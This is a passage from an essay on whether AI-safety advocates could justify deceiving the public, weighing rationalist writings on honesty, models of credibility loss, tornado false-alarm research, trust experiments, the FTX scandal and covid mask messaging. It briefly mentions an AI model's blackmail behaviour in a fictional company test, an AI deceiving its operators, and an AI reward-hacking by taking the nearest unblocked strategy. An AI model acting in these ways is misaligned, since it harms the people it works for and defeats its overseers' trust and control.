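Yudkowsky does not treat every such rule as absolute. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. When the watchman discovered them, Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to ignore them. Haukelid thought of warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely would not have got the bomb anyway, but he says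 he cannot condemn what Haukelid did.

Haukelid's deception is probably the closest of the rationalists' examples to deception about AI. He deceived an innocent man to prevent a catastrophe, without knowing how likely the catastrophe was. But his country was under occupation, the cargo was on the ferry he meant to sink, and the deception only had to last until the ferry sank. A campaigner who invents an incident has to mislead the public for years, and relies on that same public to choose the right policy.

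### What a lie needs to survive

Another argument is that a liar may not know which other facts he has to hide. Yudkowsky's example in *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) is a person who picks up a pebble in a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach, without knowing what a geologist can tell from a pebble. The companion essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* explains that there may be many facts to hide, because a pebble's crystals hold information about how it formed, even the mass of the planet it formed on.

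Someone who challenges a lie will cite a fact that contradicts it, and the liar must then deny that fact too. Yudkowsky thinks these denials tend to become more general. Creationists defending a claim about human origins must first deny facts about the retina and the brain. Most find it easier to reject the whole theory of evolution, which they defend by misrepresenting what scientists mean by "theory". In the end, they may deny that beliefs need evidence at all. Anyone who accepts this can defend any false belief, including ones unrelated to the original lie.

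This could happen to an AI advocate who claims that the fictional engineer in Anthropic's blackmail test was real. If a journalist asks for the engineer's name, she might answer that the company is protecting him. If the journalist then points out that the system card describes the emails as fictional, she might say that companies write system cards to hide what really happened. She would then have told her supporters to distrust one of the best public sources of evidence about dangerous behaviour in AI models, even though she would want them to believe the next card that reports something alarming and true.

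In a footnote to his pebble example, Yudkowsky acknowledges that a geologist told him most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not have told a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. He took the correction as more proof that liars don't know what experts know. It is, but it also shows that a lie can survive an expert's inspection by luck. One commenter objected that skilled deceivers know what they are doing, and that a superintelligent AI would not become stupid by lying to its operators. A careful liar can also change only a small detail that nobody can check.

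These objections seem right about lies in general. A person can lie about his weekend for years without damaging his ability to reason. But a lie that changed AI policy would have to be about something important, and companies with a lot of money at stake would pay people to investigate it. Rationalists also work out their estimates on public forums, so they could not easily mislead voters without misleading one another.

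### Is it ever useful to deceive oneself?

Yudkowsky is stricter about self-deception than about lying to others. A liar knows the truth and can change course when the lie becomes dangerous, but people who have deceived themselves can't even guess how much harm the false belief will do. He gives the example of someone who finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor. The belief may have comforted that person for decades, but this one failure outweighs all that comfort. *Ethical Injunctions* accepts that some people have been better off with false beliefs, but picking those beliefs in advance is hard, like picking winning lottery numbers.

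Nate Soares, who later led the AI-safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, disagreed in a 2014 LessWrong post called "The Dark Arts of Rationality". He recommended some deliberately irrational techniques for getting more done, but warned that they were dangerous. One was to keep a useful false belief in a mental compartment, so that it affected motivation but not serious judgments. While working, for instance, he could believe that nothing was beyond his grasp, although he knew that some things were.

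The disagreement is smaller than the post's title suggests. Yudkowsky describes people who, before facing a Gestapo officer, try to convince themselves that they are hiding nobody. He doesn't count this as real self-deception because they still know the truth, and Soares could say much the same about his compartments. Soares denies that a mind has to be consistent in every context to work well. Neither man settles the empirical question of whether a person can keep a useful belief from affecting other decisions. Even if Soares is right, his argument does not extend to deceiving the public. He chose his own false belief, knew it was false, and could drop it if it did harm, none of which is true of a deceived voter.

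### Honesty about when one would lie

Any rule against lying has to account for the murderer at the door, or in the rationalists' usual version, the Nazis looking for Jews in the attic. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) begins with a strict code he says he grew up with, which he calls the wizard's code after a novel by Ursula Le Guin. Wizards may keep secrets and tell the truth in subtle ways, but they never say anything literally false. He thinks the code helps people believe the speaker when it matters, and that asking whether each sentence is true trains people to notice how often they say things that aren't quite true. But he would lie to the Nazis, so he couldn't honestly claim to follow it.

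He considered protecting secrets without lying by always answering "I can't confirm or deny that", whether or not there is anything to hide. Intelligence agencies use this answer, and rationalists call it Glomarization, after a secret American ship. It works for a narrow subject, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons. It fails for a person who may one day have to hide a fugitive, because he would have to refuse every day of his life to say where he was the night before. Even if he did, Nazis looking for the fugitive would still search his attic.

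Yudkowsky proposes instead that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and answer frankly when asked in what circumstances they would lie. Their answer should be general enough not to give away a particular secret. He treats lying about one's own rules as an extremely serious violation, because the code is meant to let listeners always find out how far to trust what they hear.

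The code permits more than lying to Nazis. Yudkowsky would lie to a friend who casually asked what he did last night if he had spent it hiding a marijuana seller from the police. He would not lie to conceal a secret date, because he could simply refuse to answer. He is unsure whether he would lie to hide a bank robbery he had committed during a temporary mental breakdown. He would try to get by with technically true answers but might conceal it, though he would still tell people who depended on his mental stability. In his review of the essay (2019), Ben Pace counts lying to free a friend unjustly imprisoned by a corrupt government as permitted.

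Yudkowsky says in capital letters that people may not lie just because they would admit it when asked. Before telling a lie, he says, they should ask whether they would be willing to defend it publicly as something even an unusually honest person ought to do. This resembles Bok's publicity test, but Yudkowsky adds a duty to answer questions. An AI advocate willing to invent an incident to slow AI would have to say so if asked, and most people would take a refusal to answer as an admission.

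Yudkowsky was unsure that the code would work. He thought people disregard a rule unless they consider it absolute, so explaining the exceptions might make them lie more. He also worried that the idea was too subtle for most people, perhaps including rationalists, and he was not certain that others value the literal truth as much as he does. He cites a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 people, which found that speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their listeners often thought the opposite. If that is right, a person who avoids false statements but omits a lot may be protecting his own conscience more than his listeners.

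### Misleading people with true sentences

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, thought that Yudkowsky had worked hard on the wrong problem. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), he asks when his readers last needed to tell an unambiguous lie, one that somebody could prove false in front of their friends, and says he can hardly remember needing to himself. But everyone chooses their words for reasons other than informing people, even if they only mention facts that make them look good. He argues that language is so flexible that a speaker can nearly always find an interpretation that makes a misleading sentence true.

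He compares the wizard's code to a patch on a badly designed AI. If programmers tell an AI to make people happy and it starts giving them heroin, they can forbid heroin, but the AI may switch to cocaine because it takes the nearest strategy that nobody has blocked. In the same way, a person with a strong motive to mislead who has sworn never to say anything false will learn to mislead with true statements, and may become very good at it while feeling proud of his honesty.

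Davis illustrates this with a scene from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new metal because a private company invented it. Davis imagines the young scientist who has to write the statement, knowing that the metal passed every test. The scientist writes that a crack "may" appear after heavy use, asks himself whether this is literally true, and finds that it is. Every sentence in the statement is literally true, but readers conclude that the metal is unsafe. The advocate who attributes the blackmail story to "Anthropic's own safety report" is doing the same thing, and she doesn't break the wizard's code by doing it.

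This is a serious objection to the wizard's code, but it is weaker against meta-honesty. In the summary at the top of his essay, Yudkowsky requires people to be frank about when they would "lie or mislead", though his later, fuller statement of the rule mentions only lying. Under the broader wording, if someone asked the advocate whether she would ever let people believe the engineer was real, she would have to give a straight answer. But somebody has to think of the question, and she has to realise that she is misleading people, which Davis's scientist probably doesn't.

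*On lies and liars* proposes calling people liars if they predictably make others more wrong over time, whether or not their statements are literally true. The scientist would count as a liar under this test. The test has the advantage of being based on the listener's beliefs, which is where deception does its harm. But it also counts people who are sincerely and persistently mistaken as liars, so each side in the dispute over AI risk could call the other side liars merely for disagreeing.

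Davis admits that he has no better theory of honesty. He also accepts that a ban on literal lies does some good. An enemy who can only choose among facts has fewer ways to hurt people than one who can invent them. Similarly, advocates who can't lie about the blackmail test are limited in how frightening they can make it sound.

### Weapons that favour the side that is right

Some people reply that truthfulness is a luxury in a fight for survival. One critic of the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought rationalists were foolish to reject effective but dishonest tactics. He compared such tactics to bullets, which are neither good nor bad, and said that in a real war people should want their own side to use them as well as possible. Alexander (2014), in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, answered that even countries at war agree to limit their weapons. He added that,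 by the critic's logic, people should also murder their opponents whenever they can get away with it.

Alexander himself thinks civilisation depends on people keeping to shared rules even when they could break them unpunished. He thinks liberalism spreads because communities that keep such rules are good to live in, so more people want to join. One reader complained that the essay confuses being pleasant with obeying the rules that let people live together. The distinction matters for AI because an advocate can keep the rule against deception while being extremely rude about AI companies. The argument also doesn't cover cases where the rules have already broken down. If companies mislead the public about safety, advocates who stay honest may lose without persuading anyone to join them.

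Alexander's later essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) gives advocates a reason to stay honest even if their opponents don't. It calls violence and stirring documentaries symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. A documentary can move an audience to tears over a smoker with lung cancer or over a man whom tobacco-funded research saved from another disease. Logical debate is asymmetric, because in good conditions the side that is right has better evidence and more experts to cite. Lies are symmetric by this definition, since a company executive can falsely claim that the control problem is solved as easily as a campaigner can falsely claim that a chatbot blackmailed a real man.

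Whether lying helps advocates bring about the right result depends on how likely they are to be right. Suppose the side that is right wins 60% of honest debates, while a side that lies to an honest opponent wins 65% of the time whether it is right or wrong. If advocates have a 70% chance of being right, lying produces the right result 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35), which is worse than honest debate. If they have a 90% chance of being right, lying produces it 62% of the time, which is slightly better. On these made-up numbers, lying improves the odds of the right result only when advocates have more than about an 83% chance of being right. If their opponents start lying equally well, the right side wins half the time, however confident the advocates are.

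The argument therefore has the least force for advocates who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, since they can answer that they are above the threshold. But people on both sides of a dispute often feel that sure, and some of them must be wrong. Honest debate is also how the advocates would find out if they were wrong.

Alexander acknowledges that the conditions he has in mind, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, may never occur. Debate is slow and only reaches people willing to take part in good faith, but he thinks people give up on it too soon. When he published a case against Donald Trump on his blog, several Trump supporters told him that it had shifted their views or made them uncomfortable, though it did not change their votes. He also describes two teams of researchers who disagreed about whether correcting people's mistakes makes them hold on to those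 mistakes more firmly. The teams ran a larger study together instead of attacking each other, and found that corrections mostly don't backfire. These examples are encouraging for honest advocates, but they fall well short of showing that honest argument will convince people of the truth about AI in time.

True statements can be symmetric weapons too. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. So the asymmetry holds in debates where people try to give a fair account of the evidence, and an advocate who merely avoids false statements gets little benefit from it.

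### Deciding as if everyone knew

The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano offered consequentialists a way to be trustworthy without giving up their theory. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he says that he aims to choose the action whose consequences he likes best, while pretending that choosing an action causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If he is considering breaking a promise, he therefore imagines that the other person knew he would break it and might never have relied on him.

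Christiano's test rules out Sidgwick's secret exceptions, since an act that is right only if it stays secret fails the test. An advocate who is considering inventing an incident has to imagine that voters already know she does such things, so her story would fail for the same reason as an announced policy of lying. Lying to the murderer at the door still passes, because a householder known to protect his friends loses nothing he ought to want.

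LessWrong's page on the *ethical injunction* gives a similar example. A man planning a murder confesses to a priest only because he expects the priest to keep it secret. If priests reported planned murders, each report might seem to save a life, but murderers would stop confessing and priests could no longer save anyone this way. AI safety advocates sometimes depend on the same kind of trust, for instance when an engineer tells them about a safety problem at her company.

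Under Christiano's test, people choose as if everybody knew what kind of person they are. A strict consequentialist can object that if nobody will in fact find out, the assumption makes his calculation inaccurate, and an accurate one might show that he should lie. Part of the answer is that people are often good at guessing one another's character, so the assumption may be closer to the truth than the belief that one can hide it. That makes the test a useful correction for most people, but it doesn't justify the test to someone who really can keep a secret.

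*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect his reputation. The essay raises a similar doubt about Christiano's approach, since someone who keeps his word only because of the good results may one day meet an argument that convinces him to break it. It suggests that consequentialists turn themselves into people who would refuse to lie anyway.

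### Is this intrinsic value or a better calculation?

For the most part, these arguments do not show that truthfulness is good in itself. Yudkowsky says so about his own. He would not recommend "the ends don't justify the means" to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates, because they would lack the bias that makes humans need it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means* he describes the rule as "still ultimately consequentialism", for beings who know they can't trust their own decisions from moment to moment. The arguments about one lie requiring others, Alexander's asymmetric weapons and Christiano's imagined publicity also depend on results. Without the bias, the risk of discovery and the harm to public debate, these arguments give no reason to object to a lie that helps.

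Two views in Yudkowsky's essays don't fit this pattern. He values curiosity apart from its uses, but curiosity is a reason to find out the truth, not to tell it to others. In *Meta-Honesty* he also says that speaking truthfully is good for his soul and a way of respecting the truth. This sounds like valuing truthfulness for its own sake, though he reports it as his own experience and expects it to hold for others without arguing that it must.

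Williams tried to explain how something could be both useful and valuable in itself. He imagined a simple community whose members need to pool information, since one person may have seen a predator or a source of food that the others have not. Each member would sometimes gain by withholding a fact or lying about it. If people were truthful only when it benefited them, they couldn't rely on each other when it mattered most, so pooling information works only if they value truthfulness for its own sake. Williams thought that something has intrinsic value if people need, or nearly need, to treat it as good in itself and can make sense of doing so in terms of other things they care about. For truthfulness, these might include loyalty, self-respect and a dislike of manipulating people.

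One criticism is that this shows only that it is useful to *believe* that truthfulness is good in itself. A consequentialist who has read Williams could remember why the belief is useful and go back to weighing the consequences of each lie. The second condition is meant to prevent that. A man who is loyal to his friends doesn't drop them on learning that loyalty helped his ancestors survive, because by then he has reasons for loyalty that come from the friendships. Someone who hates manipulating people has a similar reason to be truthful, whatever the original use of the attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether anything more could be required to make truthfulness, or any other value, valuable in itself.

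So the rationalist arguments succeed mainly as instrumental reasons to become someone who values honesty for its own sake. An AI advocate who treats honesty as a tool has to reconsider lying every time somebody produces a higher estimate of the risk. One who values it for its own sake needs a much stronger reason to consider lying at all, and her listeners can rely on that. She could still sacrifice honesty for something more important, as Haukelid did on the ferry, but in his place she would think she had wronged the watchman by deceiving him, even if she had to do it.

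## When does the damage to credibility outweigh what a lie gains?

Even an advocate who sees honesty only as a tool has a use for it, because her work is largely to warn people, and a warning does no good if nobody believes it. A lie may gain her something now, but it may also reduce her credibility, meaning how far an audience changes its beliefs because she in particular says something. Nobody has measured these gains and losses for AI advocacy, so any numbers given for them are illustrative.

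### The break-even chance of exposure

Let *g* be the good a lie does if it stays hidden, *L* the harm if someone exposes it, and *d* the probability of exposure. The expected value of the lie is

(1 − *d*) × *g* − *d* × *L*,

which is above zero only if *d* is less than *g*/(*g* + *L*). Suppose the lie would do one unit of good. Suppose also that the advocate's honest warnings would do 0.9 units a year over the next ten years, and that after an exposure everyone would ignore them. Then *g* is 1, *L* is 9, and the lie pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. This assumes that exposure also undoes whatever the lie achieved. If a law passed because of the lie would survive the scandal, she keeps the gain either way and the limit is *g*/*L*, or about 11%, which is hardly different.

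The chance of exposure grows with time and with the number of lies. A lie with a 2% chance of coming out each year passes the 10% limit in its sixth year and has an 18% chance of coming out within ten. Now suppose the advocate tells twenty lies, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure. All twenty stay hidden only about 36% of the time, and the first exposure will send journalists back to check the other nineteen. If one exposure discredits them all and loses her the nine units of credibility, the twenty lies are worth about 1.4 units in total, rather than the ten she would expect from valuing each separately at half a unit. On these figures she should stop at ten or eleven, and telling more than twenty-seven is worse than telling none.

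The formula restrains people much less when they have little credibility to lose. If an obscure campaigner's honest warnings would do only 0.05 units of good a year, her *L* is 0.5 and she can accept a 67% chance of exposure. She may struggle to get anyone to repeat her lie, but the risk to her own credibility gives her little reason to be careful.

### What a warning is worth to the listener

The size of *L* depends on how listeners react to false warnings. Imagine a listener who thinks each possible danger has a 10% chance of being real and knows that the speaker warns about every real one. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, 100 are real and lead to warnings. If the speaker also warns about 5% of the 900 that aren't real, that adds 45 false warnings. Then 100 of the 145 warnings are true, so hearing one should raise her belief that the danger is real from 10% to 69%. If the speaker instead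 warns about half of the 900, there are 450 false warnings, and her belief should rise only to 18%.

| How often the speaker warns when there is no danger | Listener's belief after a warning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 11% | 50% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

False warnings make true ones less persuasive. If this listener would support a costly halt to AI training only when she thought the danger more likely than not, a speaker whose false-warning rate was much above 11% could not win her support even when the danger was real.

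In this calculation, invented incidents, honest mistakes and missed forecasts about AI all raise the false-warning rate equally. But real listeners have to estimate that rate, and their estimate depends on why a warning was false. Suppose a listener is 99% sure that a speaker is careful, with a false-warning rate of 5%, and gives a 1% chance to the speaker being reckless, with a rate of 50%. A warning raises her belief in the danger to 67%. If that warning turns out to be an honest mistake, the next one still raises it to 55%. If it turns out to be a lie, and she believes careful speakers never lie, she concludes that the speaker is reckless, and the next warning raises her belief to only 18%.

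A speaker benefits less from being sincere if listeners trust him less to start with. If a listener begins only 80% sure that the speaker is careful, a warning leaves her 44% sure that it is true. After one honest mistake, the next warning leaves her only 23% sure, not much better than the 18% after a lie. Many people who hear about AI risk are probably closer to this second listener, so those who warn them need to avoid honest mistakes as well as lies.

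### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Real listeners may not reason this way. Tornado warnings offer a test, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn whether a tornado came. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes did more harm in places with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they defined the false-alarm rate over different areas and periods. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama,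 were false in 2011, a year of devastating tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017). In the article, the forecaster James Spann has no doubt that this killed people.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* uses four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states to compare what residents said about false alarms with the actual record in their counties. Its findings go against the earlier evidence that false alarms make people complacent. People who tell a survey that they would take shelter may not do so. But casualty figures cannot show why people died, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the economists did not adjust for. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, one household may think the warning was wrong while another feels lucky. The casualty evidence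 is probably more relevant, though it leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

Sheltering from a tornado takes a family perhaps half an hour, so a one-in-four chance that the warning is right is reason enough to do it. Halting AI training would require a far greater sacrifice, and people will want to be surer before they support it. False alarms should therefore hurt the credibility of AI advocates more than that of weather forecasters. But people learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, while a claim about AI may stay unsettled for years, so someone who lies about AI has more time before the lie can hurt her credibility.

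Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but then they miss more tornadoes. Honest advocates face the same choice, and they can't catch real dangers early without raising some false alarms. Lying adds false alarms without helping anyone catch more real dangers.

### How long does distrust last?

Tornado forecasters are wrong without being dishonest. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) was designed to separate the effect of a lie from the effect of merely behaving badly. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a trust game over seven rounds. In each round a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was actually a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Players saw these choices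 whether or not they had passed the money.

The partner also lied to half the players. Before the first round he promised to return $12, and before the second he promised that this time he really would. The lies worked at first. In the fitted model, players who had received them were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round two. In round three the two groups were equally wary. Then, as the partner behaved well, the players he had not lied to recovered their trust faster. The gap was 15 points in round four, 30 in round five and 36 in round six. The model's estimate of the long-run gap was 37 points, with a standard error of 17. These figures are for players who received no later promise or apology.

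A promise to behave better raised passing in round three by 58 points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if he had. An apology had no reliable effect, although it was for taking the money and did not mention the lies.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers". Five rounds of good behaviour are too few to establish that, and the long-run figure is a projection. The lies were also selfish, told to strangers for small sums, and players might be more forgiving of someone who had lied to protect them. Health officials' dealings with the public during the covid pandemic are a closer comparison in that respect. But the experiment made trust easier to regain, because players had to keep watching the liar behave well, whereas a newspaper editor who has caught an advocate lying can stop taking her calls.

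### Why do other advocates pay for one advocate's lie?

The formula so far includes only the liar's own credibility. Suppose she also has ten colleagues, each with nine units of credibility, and each loses a tenth of it if someone exposes her. Then *L* is 18 instead of 9, and the limit on the chance of exposure falls from 10% to about 5%. With a hundred colleagues, it falls to 1%. Including colleagues' losses therefore rules out many of the lies the formula would otherwise allow an obscure campaigner, who has little credibility of her own but can still damage other people's.

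Listeners have a good reason to judge advocates by one another's conduct. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models a group's reputation as an aggregate of its members' reputations. Outsiders use the group's past to predict what a member will do because they see each member's own record only imperfectly. The group's reputation would not matter if they could see every record perfectly, but no member would have a reason to protect that reputation if individual records were completely hidden.

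An earlier version, Tirole (1993), applies the idea to corruption. Employers choose whether to give a worker an important task or a safer one, where cheating does less harm. Some workers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat if it pays. If cheating becomes unusually profitable for one period, the workers in the last group cheat. This damages their records, so they have less to gain from honesty and go on cheating. New workers arrive with clean records, but employers can't tell them from old cheats whom nobody has caught, so they give them the safer task. If the suspicion lasts long enough, honesty stops being worthwhile for the newcomers who respond to incentives. They cheat too, and the next newcomers face the same suspicion.

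In this model, one bad period can do lasting damage that one good period does not repair. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example rather than a general law, and in the 1996 version he works out the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

A journalist who receives a warning about AI is in much the same position as the employer. She can put it on the front page or treat it cautiously, and she rarely has time to investigate the researcher who sent it. If an AI-safety group has recently invented an incident, an honest researcher reporting a real one may get the cautious treatment. The researcher might then be tempted to exaggerate to get attention, although Tirole's model also includes people who stay honest whatever happens. Nobody can dismiss a dishonest advocate from the cause of AI safety the way a company can dismiss a dishonest employee to protect its name. Other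 advocates can only correct her publicly and make their own evidence easy to check.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 damaged trust within the effective altruism movement. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known supporters, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. That December Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, surveyed 1,312 effective altruists. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. In the survey, 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting staff of FTX and its sister company, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles.

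So a large minority held the fraud partly against people who had not committed it. Members could reasonably blame leaders for having trusted Bankman-Fried, so this need not have been guilt by association. Most respondents still trusted the main organisations. The survey could also have missed people who had already left in disgust, or attracted the angriest people.

People outside effective altruism mostly didn't connect the movement with FTX's collapse. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that only 13 of 233 students who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or its founder when interviewers asked about the movement. In surveys of the American public, about 1% of those who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. The few who knew of both thought much worse of the movement, by about one and a half standard deviations, though that estimate is very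 uncertain.

Behaviour changed more than these opinions suggest. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) reports that the rate at which people signed a pledge to give away part of their income fell by about 70%. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. Some of this must have had other causes, since the movement had lost one of its largest sources of money, the pledge's organisers had paused their campaigns during the crisis, and other scandals followed. A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, found that average satisfaction among 398 members was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 measured just after the collapse. However, members remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were now, and the researchers thought it plausible that satisfaction had fallen further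 and then partly recovered. Of those surveyed, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas.

FTX was an enormous financial fraud, so an invented story about a chatbot would probably do less harm. But the surveys suggest that the harm depends heavily on who finds out. Most voters would probably never hear that an advocate had been caught lying. The officials, journalists and researchers who follow AI closely are the most likely to hear, and she needs them to take her next warning seriously.

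### What if there is little time left?

Credibility is valuable because of what a person can do with it later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, since words alone can't establish that he is reliable. But a person who means to mislead has a reason to build up the same record, and at some point he may gain more if he "cashes in" on it. An advocate who believes that catastrophe is close may think that point has arrived, because she will have no use for a good reputation if everyone will soon be dead.

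Her argument holds under the formula. If only two years remain, and her honest warnings would still do 0.9 units of good a year, *L* falls from 9 to 1.8 and she can accept up to a 36% chance of exposure. With one year left, she can accept up to 53%. There is also less time for anyone to catch her, so a 2% annual chance of exposure adds up to only about 4% over two years.

Reinhard Selten devised a game that illustrates an extreme version of this problem. A chain store faces a possible competitor in each of a series of towns, and it could start a price war in the first town to frighten off the rest. It won't fight in the last town, because nobody is left to frighten. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would frighten nobody either. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so a reputation for fighting is worthless from the start. Kreps and Wilson (1982),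 in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this changes if the competitors are slightly unsure of the store's motives. Even a small chance that the store likes fighting gives it a reason to act as if it does, until near the end. By analogy, an advocate with a known deadline still has reason to be honest for most of the time before it, but not necessarily in the last few months.

However, she doesn't know how long she has. If she thinks catastrophe is equally likely to be two years or ten years away, her expected *L* is 5.4 and the limit is about 16%, much closer to the original 10% than to 36%. If she lies and the danger turns out to be ten years away, people may ignore her warnings for eight of those years.

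The calculation also assumes that credibility is worth the same amount every year. If powerful AI is two years away, governments will have to make their most important decisions about it before then, and whether they believe her will matter more than in an ordinary year. If all the good she could have done in ten years now depends on the next two, *L* is still 9.

Her listeners can think about deadlines too. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, the researchers told players that the seventh round was the last. The partner had returned $9 four times in a row, and some players had his written promise to do so in every round "including the last one". Players still passed the money significantly less often than in the round before, presumably because they saw that he no longer had a reason to behave well. An advocate who tells the public that humanity has two years left can raise the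 same suspicion, even among listeners who doubt her forecast, because they can see that she believes it and may think she has nothing to lose by lying.

A lie that buys time also gives people more time to expose it. If an invented incident persuades a government to halt AI training for three years, the halt's opponents will have those years to uncover the lie and every reason to try. The liar will also need people to believe her again when the halt comes up for renewal.

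These replies fail if the decision is a few days away, nobody could reverse it afterwards, and the lie would almost certainly go undiscovered until then. Haukelid's lie on the ferry met those conditions, but a lie meant to slow AI for years would not.

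## What happened to trust when health officials shaded the truth?

In early 2020, a new coronavirus was spreading, American hospitals were running short of masks, and worried people were buying up the supply. A lie looks most excusable in a short emergency like this. Health officials told healthy people that they did not need masks, and a few weeks later told almost everybody to wear one. It is not certain that the first advice was a lie, or that lying made Americans lose trust in public health, although critics have since called the advice a noble lie and blamed it for that loss.

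### Did officials lie about masks?

The dispute centres on Anthony Fauci, who then directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. On 5 February 2020 Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, emailed him to ask whether she should take a mask to the airport. Reason magazine's *Anthony Fauci May Not Have 'Lied' About Face Masks* quotes his reply. He wrote that masks were really for infected people and that the typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus", though it might help slightly against droplets. He did not recommend that she wear one.

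Officials soon gave the public the same message more bluntly. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted that people should stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public, and added that a shortage would endanger health workers. CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) reports that Fauci told *60 Minutes* on 8 March, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." He said that masks might block some droplets but protected people less than they thought, and that buying them could leave too few for those who really needed them. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth masks in public. According to PolitiFact, the agency attributed the change to studies of people who spread the virus without symptoms.

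Fauci later said the early advice was partly due to the mask shortage. In June he told a financial news site that public-health experts had been worried because masks were "in very short supply", The Hill reported. On 1 July he told National Public Radio that the mixed message was "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers" but had been "detrimental" (Michigan Public, *Fauci: Mixed Messaging On Masks Set U.S. Public Health Response Back*, 2020). Later that month he told *The Washington Post* that officials had given the advice because masks were scarce and because they had not realised how many people were spreading the virus without symptoms.

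Many critics took this as a confession. In *Public Health Tells Noble Lies*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2022) writes that Fauci did not believe it when he told people they had no reason to wear masks, that he said it to save the supply for health workers, and that he later acknowledged the lie.

Another explanation is that Fauci meant what he said. Quillette's *Masking Uncertainty in Public Health* points out that researchers had run ten randomised trials of masks in the community between 1946 and 2019. A review of that evidence, which a CDC journal published the day after Fauci's email, found no sign that surgical masks reduced confirmed influenza, whether sick or healthy people wore them. Many people were suspicious at the time because they didn't see why nurses needed masks if masks didn't work. No senior official gave the public the explanation in the review, which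 is that health workers wear surgical masks to keep from contaminating patients' wounds and to protect themselves from splashes of bodily fluids.

The email is the best evidence of what Fauci believed, and it suggests he was sincere. He had little reason to mislead Burwell, since her one mask would have made no difference to hospitals, yet he told her in private what he was soon telling the country. His remark to National Public Radio shows that the shortage influenced the message, but he did not admit to thinking the message was false. He also did not hide the shortage, which he mentioned on *60 Minutes*. Sandman's claim that Fauci acknowledged a lie goes beyond what Fauci said.

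The advice still wasn't candid. The trials had tested surgical masks, mostly against influenza, and could not show that masks of every kind would fail against a new virus. Adams used capital letters and acknowledged no such uncertainty. Reason's article also finds the explanation for the reversal unconvincing, because a letter in a leading medical journal had warned on 30 January that people without symptoms might spread the virus, and another in mid-February estimated that 31% of infected people had none. In April officials began recommending homemade masks as confidently as they had dismissed shop-bought ones in March. Later research did not fully justify either position. A review in *The Lancet* that June found, with low certainty, that masks might greatly reduce infection, and a Danish trial found no statistically significant protection for wearers.

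The most likely fault is that officials hid how unsure they were, perhaps because a firm instruction seemed more likely to stop people buying masks. This would be deception by omission if they meant people to think the question was settled. They could have said that masks might help a little, that nobody knew how much, and that nurses needed the available ones first. We don't know whether people would have listened, but many Americans bought or made masks despite the instruction. The episode is still open to dispute, and the Harvard Kennedy School teaching case *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) presents both the supporters' and the critics' accounts.

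### The moving herd-immunity figure

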